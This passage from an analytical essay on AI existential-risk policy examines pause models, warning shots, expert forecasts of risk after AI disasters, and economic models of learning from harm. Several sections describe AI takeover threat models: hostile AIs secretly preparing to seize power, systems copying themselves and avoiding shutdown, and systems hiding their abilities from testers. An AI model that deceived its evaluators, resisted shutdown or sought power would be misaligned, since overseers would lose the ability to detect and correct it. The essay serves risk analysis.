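The slower takeoff is no safer, because Gan adjusts the model so that a single developer at full speed still faces a 75% risk. The leader does best to begin its pause in month 14.8 if the takeoff is slower, and immediately if it is faster.

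In the first column, a joint pause lowers the risk more than a pause by the leader alone, almost entirely because it lasts longer. A twelve-month joint pause leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. But two countries can pause together for more than a year, which the leader cannot do alone without losing its lead.

The first two columns assume that when one country completes its takeoff, the danger from the other ends, for example because the winner intervenes. Gan calls this a substantive assumption, not a result. The last column drops this assumption, and the risk is then 79% even with a joint pause, because the second country still has to complete its takeoff with less safety knowledge. The estimated benefit of a pause therefore depends at least as much on what happens to the slower country as on the pause itself.

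The 6.7% also assumes that both countries comply with the pause for two years. Computing power accumulates during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. After two years, the follower would need 5.7 months to catch up instead of twelve. In Gan's main example, which uses invented values for what each country has at stake, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after 18.9 months. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, it can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

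Restraint by one side can backfire. If the leading country caps its own monthly risk while the other races, global risk rises from 80% to 97%. This happens because the cap slows the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up.

Companies face a similar problem. In Gan's model of three competing companies, if one company nearly stops its capability research, the overall risk falls only from 75% to 57%, because its rivals slow down only a little. The same limit on all three lowers the risk to 6%, though the takeoff lasts 69 months. If a disaster embarrassed just one company into nearly stopping, the risk would therefore fall by about a quarter as much as it would under a common rule.

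### If a disaster triggered the pause

Neither of the November papers includes a warning shot. The pauses happen because governments or companies choose them, and the only disaster in the model is the final one. But we can use the results as q₀ and q₁, the eventual risks without a warning and after one. Suppose a survivable disaster at the start led both countries to pause for 24 months. In the baseline, q₀ would be 80% and q₁ would be 6.7%. If such a disaster had only a 30% chance of happening, the overall risk would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 6.7%, or 58%.

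A later disaster leaves less danger to prevent and a more dangerous system already in operation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has a formula for this. If A is the hazard still ahead, w the current state hazard per month and m the monthly growth of safety knowledge during a pause of d months, the hazard from then on is

A·e^(−md) + w·(1 − e^(−md))/m.

The first part of the formula is the danger after development resumes, and the second is the danger during the pause. Suppose a single developer responds to a disaster by pausing for twelve months and moving its capability-research computing power into safety, so that m is 0.186. The hazard ahead then shrinks to 11% of its former size, but the pause adds 4.8 times w. The next table shows the formula's results for disasters at different dates. In the last column, the developer also switches off its dangerous systems during the pause,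 which makes w zero.

| Month of the disaster | Remaining risk with no pause | With a 12-month pause | With a pause and the systems off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 15% | 14% |
| 12 | 71% | 20% | 12% |
| 15 (halfway up the capability scale) | 65% | 31% | 11% |
| 17 | 48% | 61% | 7% |

A pause alone in month 17 raises the risk, because the state hazard has reached 18% a month, up from 0.2% at the start, and the developer keeps running the system for another year. The same pause is very effective when combined with a block on operation, so a late response needs both. After an early disaster, the pause alone provides nearly all the benefit. The last column is optimistic because it assumes that researchers learn just as quickly when they cannot run the systems they are studying.

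The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Gan tests a version of this idea. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete along the way, the best time to begin a twelve-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. A government that paused early in response to a warning would therefore face only slightly more risk than if it had waited, even if the AI Futures Project is right about late research.

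It could lose far more by reacting slowly. Three-quarters of the hazard in a full-speed takeoff falls in the last three months. If a disaster happened in month 15 and governments took three months to agree on a pause, the takeoff would already be over.

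## Does a disaster show that the danger is greater, or make it smaller?

The four-state model and Gan's hazard equation both treat the danger as known, so people in these models can respond to a disaster but never learn from it that AI is more dangerous than they had thought. But nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so a disaster would be evidence as well as a reason to act. That evidence should usually raise people's estimate of the chance of extinction, although a good response to the disaster would lower the chance itself.

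A forecast of the risk after a disaster combines the two effects, which makes it easy to misread. People who have just been in hospital are more likely to die within a year than other people because they were already ill, even when treatment helped them. Similarly, worlds that have had an AI disaster could be in more danger than worlds that have not, even if every disaster made the world it struck safer.

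### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI is dangerous and a 60% chance that it is mild. If people carry on as they are, the chance of human extinction is 50% in the dangerous case and 5% in the mild case, so the overall risk is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. A warning shot has a 60% chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is mild. When one happens, people respond, and the response halves the remaining risk.

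The table follows 2,000 worlds that start out this way.

| | Dangerous | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a warning | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Of these, extinct if nobody responds | 240 | 6 | 246 |
| Of these, extinct with the response | 120 | 3 | 123 |
| Worlds without a warning | 320 | 1,080 | 1,400 |
| Of these, extinct | 160 | 54 | 214 |

The chance of extinction is 123 in 600 (20.5%) after a warning and 214 in 1,400 (15.3%) without one. The response to warnings still prevents extinction in 123 worlds, lowering the overall risk from 23% to about 17%. Someone who compared only the first two percentages would miss this reduction and might conclude that warnings are harmful.

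Worlds with a warning have a higher extinction risk because 80% of them are dangerous, compared with 40% of all worlds. Without a response, their risk would have been 41% instead of 20.5%. The difference between these figures measures the effect of the response because both describe the same 600 worlds. The response would have to remove 63% of the risk to make these worlds as safe as those without a warning, but removing half, or even a tenth, would still save lives.

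The weighted average used with the four-state model fails here. It would combine a 70% chance of no warning, at a risk of 23%, with a 30% chance of a warning, at 20.5%. The result is 22.3%, which misses most of the benefit. The formula assumes that worlds with a warning are otherwise just like the rest. If *a* is the risk that they would have faced without a response, the correct change in the overall risk is

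m × (q₁ − a) = 0.3 × (20.5% − 41%) = −6.15 percentage points.

The relevant figure depends on the decision. A government estimating how much danger remains after a disaster needs the 20.5% figure, while a company deciding whether to disclose an incident needs the difference between 20.5% and 41%. If the company hid the incident and nobody responded, the risk would stay at 41%, but the public would estimate it at about 15% because it had seen no warning.

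### Identical forecasts, opposite beliefs

Suppose a forecaster called Ana believes everything in the example. She would put the chance of a warning at 30%, and the risk of extinction at 20.5% with a warning and 15.3% without one.

Another forecaster, Ben, puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 26.3% instead of 40%. He also considers warnings weak evidence, since he puts the chance of one at 39.2% if AI is dangerous and 26.7% if it is mild. He expects no useful response to a warning, a view close to that of the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares. Ben's forecasts are the same as Ana's, at 30%, 20.5% and 15.3%, even though she thinks warnings save about six worlds in every hundred and he thinks they save none.

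Ana and Ben give the same three numbers, so telling their views apart requires another question, such as what the risk would be if a warning came and nobody responded. Ana would say 41%, and Ben would say 20.5% again.

### Experts on losing access to money, votes and movement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, ran two projects that collected forecasts of this kind. Most of the relevant answers date from the spring and summer of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. They record how well-informed people reasoned at the time and are not a current estimate of the risk.

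For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people about events that would change their minds about AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then put some of these to 11 experts who were worried about AI and to eight superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. On average, the experts gave a 17% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and the superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance.

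Of the events that could happen by 2030, the experts' forecasts depended most on "administrative disempowerment", in which AI systems shut many people in a country out of ordinary life. For example, they might freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The five experts who considered this event gave it an average chance of 37%. If it happened, they would multiply their estimates of extinction by 1.9 on average, which would raise the group's estimate from 17% to about 32%.

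Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, noted that the experts' estimates made extinction more than twice as likely with the warning shot as without it. He accepted that a warning shot would suggest a more dangerous world, but said it could also push politicians and AI companies to act. He thought it far from obvious which effect was larger, and asked why the experts seemed so confident.

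The study cannot settle this, because McCaslin and colleagues allowed the links between events to be causal or merely informative and did not ask participants which they meant. An expert who multiplied the risk by 1.9 could have been reasoning like Ana or like Ben. Another might have thought that the event itself would leave people less able to resist later.

The averages are also sensitive to individual answers. The superforecasters' estimates rose 13-fold on average if administrative disempowerment occurred, but nearly all of this came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven averaged no change. Three of them would have kept the same estimate, and one would have lowered theirs.

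How much an event can change a forecast also depends on how surprising it is. The experts gave a 66% chance that by 2030, after a costly incident, developers or other experts would conclude that a leading company's AI had behaved deceptively. Such a finding would multiply their estimates of the chance of extinction by only 1.1. Someone who already considers an event 66% likely has mostly allowed for it, and can't raise a forecast by more than about half when it happens without being inconsistent. The small figure therefore doesn't mean that the experts thought deception harmless. They might have been far more alarmed by the same finding ten years earlier.

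### The same disaster, forecast twice

The other project brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, by the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here includes extinction and any collapse that keeps the human population tiny or destitute for a million years.

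Participants forecast the effect of a single large disaster and of "escalating warning shots", a pair of disasters by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to come within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. Participants made quick forecasts for both questions, taking about ten minutes, and spent about an hour on a second forecast for the escalating pair. The table gives the concerned group's median answers and the number of people who would become more or less worried if the event happened.

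| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster (ten minutes) | 17% | 32% | 22% | 7 | 1 |
| Escalating disasters (ten minutes) | 9% | 37% | 23% | 6 | 2 |
| Escalating disasters (one hour) | 5% | 17% | 23% | 3 | 4 |

The definition of the escalating disasters was essentially the same both times, but the median forecast moved in opposite directions. Perhaps an hour gave people time to think about how governments would respond. Chance could just as well have produced the difference. Only eight concerned participants made the quick forecast and seven the longer one, and if one of the seven had switched sides, the majority would have flipped.

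Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters for the risk "conditional on" each event. A forecaster could imagine adding the disaster to an otherwise unchanged world, which isolates its effect, or consider what sort of world would have such a disaster. The researchers believe most participants did the latter, so they draw few conclusions about whether any event would be good or bad in itself.

Whether a disaster raises or lowers a forecast of extinction is weak evidence of how well the forecaster expects people to respond. In the worked example, Ana believes that a warning with no response makes extinction 2.7 times as likely as no warning. If the concerned group thought the evidence equally strong, the ten-minute forecast of escalating disasters would imply a response that removes 41% of the risk, and the one-hour forecast a response that removes 73%. Both forecasts would then reflect confidence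 that people respond well. But if the group thought that the evidence alone made extinction only 1.6 times as likely, the ten-minute forecast would imply no useful response.

Participants may also have pictured very different disasters. Economic damage counted even if nobody died, so two expensive accidents could have met the definition. So could a terrorist attack with a biological weapon that AI had made much deadlier. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who expect AI to be dangerous probably imagine worse versions of an event than people who don't. Two forecasters could therefore give different answers even if they would agree about any particular disaster.

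### When a second disaster follows

Two disasters are different evidence from one, because the second suggests that people did not respond well enough to the first. Suppose that in the worked example, the response is equally likely to remove all the danger or do nothing. On average it still halves the risk, so extinction remains 20.5% likely after a warning.

Now suppose that a second disaster can happen only if the response to the first failed, in which case its chance is again 60% if AI is dangerous and 10% if it is mild. Suppose also that people respond no better to the second disaster than to the first. The chance of a second disaster is then 25%. The risk of extinction rises to 48% if it happens and falls to 11% if it doesn't.

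One skeptic, whom the report calls James, argued that humanity would react to a harmful AI like an immune system, so a single disaster was not enough to raise his forecast. Another, called Blake, thought that a limited warning shot could lower the risk if it raised enough alarm, but he would worry more if physical harm continued or escalated.

In the one-hour forecast, the median skeptic put the risk at 1.3% if the escalating disasters happened and 0.1% if they did not. Skeptics had mostly expected AI to do little serious harm by 2030 and society to react well to early signs of trouble. Escalating disasters would have shown them wrong about both. The concerned participants already doubted that society would react well, so they would have learned less from the same events.

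### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In its reply to Aldred, the Forecasting Research Institute said that only four to six experts had forecast each event in *Conditional Trees*. It also suggested that administrative disempowerment might be a poor warning shot, which people would not react to strongly or would find hard to recover from. It noted that the concerned group in the other project, which included many of the same people, would become less worried after escalating warning shots, mostly for the reasons Aldred had given. It said the difference might come from the kind of disaster or from which few experts happened to receive the disempowerment question.

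This explanation relies on the one-hour forecast. The concerned group's risk estimate rose in the ten-minute forecast of the same escalating disasters and in the forecast of a single disaster, so two of the three results agree with *Conditional Trees*. The kind of harm may still matter, because a frozen bank account is less frightening than 100,000 deaths, and people might blame the government or bank that used the AI. But the two studies differ no more than the results within one of them do, and small samples could explain both differences.

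### What else a warning might reveal

In the worked example, a warning is evidence only about whether AI is dangerous. The participants' written reasons show that it can also be evidence about several other things. The fullest discussion was about a harmless warning, in which testers find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If this happened by 2030, eight of the 11 concerned participants would become more worried and three would become less worried.

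A participant called Xander would raise their forecast by ten percentage points, because such a finding would mean that powerful AI was coming sooner. Riley agreed that it suggested there was less time, but thought it also made an adequate policy response more likely, and could not tell which effect was larger. Zoe would be slightly reassured, because testing would have to be working well to reveal the behavior.

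Ume's forecast would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system able to pass these tests would probably be smart enough to hide its abilities, so a system that displayed them openly would most likely share its makers' goals.

Aldred made a related point about systems that conceal their intentions. In the worked example, suppose that dangerous AI hides so well that the chance of a warning is only 5% if AI is dangerous, compared with 10% if it is mild. A warning then lowers the chance that AI is dangerous from 40% to 25%. Even if nobody responds, the risk of extinction is 16% with a warning and 24% without one. A forecast could therefore fall after a disaster that had changed nothing, and readers could wrongly credit the disaster with reducing the risk, which is the reverse of the mistake they could make with the original example.

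### Forecasts that come closer to the effect

Concerned participants thought the risk would be lower in worlds where governments acted. If the United States adopted at least five of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030, the group's median risk would be 18%, compared with 28% if it did not, and all 11 would be less worried. With an enforced international pause of at least six months, the risk would be 9%, compared with 22% without one. These forecasts have the same ambiguity, because governments might regulate AI only once it had become frightening. The group gave such a pause a 5% chance, but nobody estimated how much more likely it would be after a disaster.

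Public attention to AI risk actually changed once during the project, after GPT-4 appeared. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts over the eight weeks, three said that policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. One went from 25% to 20% because the response had exceeded already fairly high expectations. For these three, the reaction to a more capable AI system outweighed anything they had learned from it about the danger. However, GPT-4 was a product release, not a disaster, and they were judging the early signs of a response before anyone could know whether it would last.

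One forecast in *Conditional Trees* separates evidence from response more directly. It is about whether, by 2050, AI systems will kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and a panel of experts will then find that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. This roughly matches the case in the worked example where nobody acts on the warning and the risk is 41%. The superforecasters gave this outcome a 6% chance, and if it happened, they would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 23 on average.

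One forecaster's strong opinion again accounts for much of that average. In a later survey, seven superforecasters considered combinations of four bad events, including the million deaths and administrative disempowerment. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the forecasts before calculating the increase, which gives less weight to one person's very large multiplier. Calculated this way, all four events together raised the forecast risk about 11-fold, less than the million deaths alone had in the earlier survey.

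Even a reliable figure for this event would combine two effects, because a failed response to a million deaths would suggest both that AI was dangerous and that governments were incompetent. To measure the value of responding, one would also need to know the risk if the response to the same disaster succeeded. The superforecasters did not forecast that case, and the experts did not forecast either case.

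## What do economic models of learning from harm recommend?

The forecasters in those two studies only had to say how a disaster would change their estimates. A regulator also has to decide how widely people may use AI before any disaster happens, and that decision affects how much harm a disaster does and how soon anyone learns of the danger. Economists who have modeled this problem disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to adopt AI faster or more slowly. They make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from and how much people can undo.

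### Trying a technology that might fail

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies a user who can choose between a safe machine with known running costs and a risky one that may be good or bad. A good risky machine costs less than the safe one, while a bad one breaks down more often and costs more. Their example is the lithium-ion battery in Boeing's 787. After the batteries were suspected of causing a series of fires, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350.

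The user doesn't know whether the risky machine is good or bad, and the only signal is a breakdown. The user can return to the safe machine at any time, with no losses beyond those from the breakdowns so far.

Let p be the chance that the risky machine is bad, λ₁ the rate at which a bad one fails and λ₀ the rate at which a good one fails. A breakdown raises p to

λ₁p/(λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)).

During a quiet period, p falls at a rate of (λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p).

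Suppose bad machines fail once every two years on average, good ones fail once every ten years, and p starts at 30%. An immediate breakdown would raise p to 68%. Four quiet years would lower it to 8%, and a breakdown at that point would bring it back to 30%. So about four quiet years cancel out one breakdown. If good machines never failed, a single breakdown would prove that the machine was bad, and no later quiet period could change that.

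How high can p go before the user should give up? In a numerical example of Keller and Rady's, the safe machine costs 2 per period and each breakdown costs 8. A bad machine breaks down once per period on average, and a good one never does. The risky machine therefore costs 8p per period, and a user who ignored the future would abandon it once p passed 25%. A user who looks ahead should continue up to

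p* = (r + λ₁)s/((rh + s)λ₁),

where s is the cost of the safe machine, h the cost of a breakdown and r the discount rate, which is 1 in the example. This gives 40%. At that level the risky machine costs 3.2 per period on average instead of 2, but it is still worth trying. If it turns out to be good, the user saves money from then on, and if it breaks down, the user can switch.

The chance to learn is therefore a reason to adopt the technology sooner, or at least to try it when the odds look poor.

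### Evidence that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models after learning that the models harm students.

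As long as no disaster happens, the estimated chance μ that one is coming falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive. This is Keller and Rady's formula for a period without failures, in the case where good machines never fail. Here, though, evidence arrives equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman justify this assumption by saying that people can recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. Society can then learn by waiting, losing only the extra output.

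When the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain in output from using the new technology, N, instead of the old one, O. On the right, μλ is the chance per year of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracketed term is the resulting loss, where δ is damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the two growth rates.

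In their main example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

If damage would be three times a sector's output, the formula implies that the sector should wait about 35 years at the lower growth rate, by which time μ has fallen to 4%, and about 48 years at the higher one. Faster growth lengthens the wait because it makes a future disaster more damaging. It also makes output in the distant future more valuable relative to output today, so a few years' delay matters less. If damage would be smaller than output, faster growth shortens the wait.

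The length of the delay depends heavily on the assumed value of λ. If a disaster would arrive ten times as fast, the sector in this example should wait only about ten and a half years, because a decade without a disaster would be much stronger evidence of safety. The starting value of 20% is also questionable. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a median expert estimate of existential risk, about 10%, to allow for lesser misuses, but the economy in their model always survives.

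### Evidence that comes from use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms become visible only when people put AI to real use. Gans calls the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing.

His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use and, if it is harmful, a larger damage d. The regulator chooses a level of adoption between zero and one for the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of that period equals the level of adoption.

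The table shows the best level of first-period adoption when b is 1, d is 4, the second period counts 90% as much as the first, and the lab has a 50% chance of detecting harm if there is any.

| Chance that AI is harmful | 10% | 20% | 28% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to learn | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning from use, reversible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Learning from use, irreversible | 100% | 69% | 42% | 0% |
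| Learning in the lab, reversible | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning in the lab, irreversible | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(These values follow from the payoffs in the model. Two of the formulas printed in the 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra.)

If there is nothing to learn, the regulator should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below b/d, or 25%. If using AI provides evidence of whether it is harmful, and people can stop using it, the limit rises to about 39%. When the chance of harm is 28%, full adoption loses 0.12 on average in the first period, but there is a 72% chance that AI proves harmless and people can use it with confidence in the second.

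If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing moves the regulator toward partial adoption. An optimistic regulator holds back a little in case bad news comes, and a moderately pessimistic one allows a partial rollout to learn more. Lab learning never gives a reason to adopt sooner, and it can justify waiting even at 20% when adoption is irreversible.

The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore largely about the factual question of whether researchers can find a given kind of harm without releasing the system. Gans notes that testing before release works well for drugs and building materials, but he thinks it works less well when people change their behavior in response to a technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. An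 AI system's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon seems much better suited to testing before release, and deliberately waiting for evidence from use would be a terrible way to learn about it.

Gans also points out that discovering a harm helps little if no alternative exists. The nuclear industry settled early on reactor designs chosen for military reasons, although others might have been safer or more efficient. He suggests funding research on AI designs that companies are neglecting, so that regulators have an alternative to switch to. In his model's terms, this would make adoption more reversible.

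### When harm comes late

In the models so far, a period without harm is good news, whether in the lab or on the market. It is much weaker evidence of safety if harm takes a long time to appear. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who controls a quantity such as the stock of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Raising it above an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe, which happens only after a random delay. The planner therefore can't tell at once whether a new level is safe, because a catastrophe may already have been triggered. In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, by contrast, a planner who reaches a new temperature without tipping knows immediately that it is safe.

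Liski and Salanié call the chance that this has happened the legacy of the past. Suppose one risky step has a chance L₀ of triggering a catastrophe. After t quiet years the legacy is

L = L₀e^(−κt)/(L₀e^(−κt) + 1 − L₀),

where κ is the rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives. With L₀ at 20% and an average delay of one year, five quiet years reduce the legacy to 0.2%. With an average delay of ten years, they reduce it only to 13%.

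The legacy can grow with repeated steps even if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose that AI developers take one new step each year, each with a 5% chance of triggering a catastrophe if none is already on its way, and that the average delay is again ten years. If no catastrophe has occurred by then, the chance that one is on its way is 30% just after the tenth step and 41% just after the twentieth. If harm appeared immediately, the absence of a catastrophe would prove that every earlier step had been safe.

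How the planner should respond to a high legacy depends on whether cutting back would limit the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice that has already cracked. The skater can't stop the ice from breaking, but can head for the shore and fall in closer to safety. If falling in far from the shore would be no worse, the skater might as well keep enjoying the skating.

The paper proves that when cutting back does little to limit the damage, the best policy takes more risk if the legacy is higher, a response the paper terms fatalism. It also proves that when cutting back limits the damage a lot, a sufficiently high legacy calls for a sharp reduction, followed by a gradual return as quiet years make the planner more confident. In a simulated pandemic with a planner who cares mainly about deaths, the best policy is a complete lockdown, after which infections climb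 back to where they started. A higher legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level of infections.

Applied to AI, the second theorem would support slowing down after an incident that made people suspect a delayed danger, and speeding up again if nothing followed. This assumes that switching systems off would reduce the harm, which it might not if a dangerous system had already copied itself beyond anyone's reach. Extinction is the extreme case, since a loss of everything can't be made smaller by having fewer systems in use. A planner who was sure that extinction was already on its way and couldn't be stopped would have no reason to be careful.

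This bleak conclusion assumes that a catastrophe, once triggered, always happens. If people could still prevent it during the delay, a high legacy would be a reason to search for the danger and remove it. A warning shot that revealed the hidden danger before the catastrophe would then be very valuable. The model does not include warning shots, because its only clear signal is the catastrophe itself, which ends the planning problem.

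### When the first clear signal may be extinction

In Keller and Rady's model and in Gans's, bad news is useful because people can act on it. If the first breakdown kills everyone, no one is left to act, and there is no longer a case for trying AI to find out whether it is dangerous. The extra adoption in the second row of the table depends on there being a second period.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that in many scenarios, rules applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, work better than restrictions imposed in advance. After extinction, there would be no courts to enforce such rules. Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, by making companies pay for smaller accidents with the same causes.

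Quiet periods are still informative, since each year of survival makes a constant annual risk of extinction look less likely. But they are evidence only about dangers people have been exposed to. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 quiet years lower the chance of a coming disaster from 20% to about 8%. If only systems that nobody had built yet could cause the disaster, the chance would still be 20%. Because AI changes quickly, the safe record of older systems may be weak evidence about the risk from new ones.

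Acemoglu and Lensman's treatment of damage is also unsuited to extinction. They subtract damage from output, dollar for dollar, and assume society is risk-neutral. They acknowledge Jones's point that damage and output may not trade off this way when the risk is existential. Their argument for waiting is more robust than their timetable, because avoiding an irreversible loss would matter even more if the loss included everyone.

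### When several developers share the danger

In *Breakdowns*, each user is more willing to experiment when there are other users, because everybody can see the results but each breakdown harms only the user whose machine fails. In the numerical example, two cooperating users should continue until the chance of a bad machine reaches 50%, compared with 40% for a single user. Two machines produce evidence twice as fast, and each user bears on average only half the harm from the first breakdown.

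An AI catastrophe could harm everyone, whichever developer caused it. Suppose that in the same example both users lose 8 from each breakdown, not just the user whose machine failed. The joint cutoff then drops to 30%, because a second machine adds to the danger for both. But a user who counted only its own losses, and whose neighbor stayed with the safe machine, would still go ahead at anything up to 40%. Between 30% and 40%, users acting separately would take a risk that they would jointly reject. Neither user in this example is trying to beat the other, so racing for a prize would be a further problem.

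Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model similarly have reason to move too early, because they ignore part of the damage to society. In one example, the damage is three times a firm's output, but the firm counts only the square root of three, or about 1.7 times its output. At the lower growth rate, it would adopt the new technology after about 27 years instead of 35. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on each sector's use of the technology equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. If regulators can't set a different tax for each sector, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until enough time has passed without a disaster.

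Both policies apply to sectors that use AI. Like a ban on public release, they may do little about systems that developers run internally.

When two sides face a shared danger, one side's restraint can sometimes encourage the other's. Liski and Salanié mention an example in which two countries share a legacy of past emissions, and one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop as well. With an ordinary shared resource, such a commitment usually encourages the other side to take more. Liski and Salanié leave the general case to future research, so it is unclear how often one side's restraint would encourage the other's with AI.

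### When the regulator overestimates the danger

All these models start from an estimate of the danger, and the estimate could be much too high. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) note in *Dark Speculation* that Acemoglu and Lensman's model requires the size of the damage to be known in advance, since the regulator learns only whether a disaster is coming. They use the term "red line event" for an imagined catastrophe whose expected cost would lead a regulator to ban or delay AI, and ask what would happen if the regulator greatly overestimated how likely or severe such an event was.

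They propose having one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They base this on an exercise in which a US government program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Keeping the groups independent should make people less likely to mistake a vivid story for a likely one. Detail can also help, because each added detail makes a story less probable.

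Most of their mathematics is about the opposite mistake, in which analysts who rely on past events miss some disasters that have never happened. If those disasters would cost $10 billion a year on average, an analyst who thought of only 30% of them would underestimate the cost by $7 billion a year. However, this calculation measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimates, so if the underwriters are too anxious, some of the apparent shortfall is their own error.

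How long an overestimate lasts depends on where evidence comes from. If evidence accumulates as time passes, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a regulator whose estimate starts at 60% instead of 20% needs about 36 years without a disaster to come down to 20%. If evidence comes only from using AI, a regulator who bans it entirely learns nothing and may never correct the mistake.

A warning shot could cause this kind of lasting error. In the first example of this section, a good machine has an 18% chance of breaking down within two years. If the machine breaks down at the start, the user's estimate of the chance that it is bad rises to 68%. A user who then switches permanently to the safe machine will be wrong about a third of the time and will never find out. A mistaken ban on AI could delay better medicine and higher incomes by decades, but people could still reverse it if they kept testing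 AI systems in contained settings during the ban.

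## Is a smaller disaster likely to come before an irreversible one?

People can respond to a warning, well or badly, only if they get one in time. The main example of the four-state model assumed a rate of warnings, w, at which half of all worlds would get one in time. The true rate depends on when dangerous AI systems would first do something that people noticed, and on whether people would survive it.

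Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* argues that weak AI systems are easier to stop than strong ones and worse at foreseeing that somebody will stop them, which is the basic reason to expect a warning. If AI systems tend to seek power that nobody meant them to have, people will plausibly see weak ones try and fail before strong ones succeed. The paper also treats AI systems doing more than $1 trillion of damage by seeking power as a separate step from humanity permanently losing power to them, so a disaster could be enormous without causing that permanent loss.

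### The most overconfident AI attacks first

The forum writer titotal simulated a similar idea in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024). The title refers to a video game clip in which one player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning. In an earlier post, titotal argued that the first AI with human-level general abilities would be "a buggy mess". Titotal expects that very intelligent machines, like very intelligent people, can hold foolish beliefs.

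The simulation has a thousand hostile AIs that are secretly preparing to take over the world. Each must guess how many years of preparation would give it a good chance of winning, say 80%. The right answer is ten years. The guesses follow a normal distribution with an average of ten and a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds are between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks once it has prepared for as long as it guessed it needed.

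Most of these AIs would probably win if they could wait as long as they planned to. But the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest guess of the thousand, which is usually more than three standard deviations below the average. In repeated runs, the first attack came most often after about 3.8 years and never close to ten. With ten hostile AIs, the most common time was about 7.5 years, and the first attack was still almost always early. With three, the first attack has a one-in-eight chance of not being early, because each guess is as likely to be too high as too low.

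These figures count only hostile AIs. If one in a hundred AIs turned hostile, a thousand AIs would include about ten attackers. titotal accepts that rarer hostility would mean fewer warnings, but points out that people would then have many friendly AIs to help them.

Developers would not release all these systems at once, so titotal also ran a version in which new ones appeared over five years. The preparation needed fell from ten years for the earliest systems to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the guesses fell from three years to one. The systems with the least accurate guesses were therefore also the first to appear. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early.

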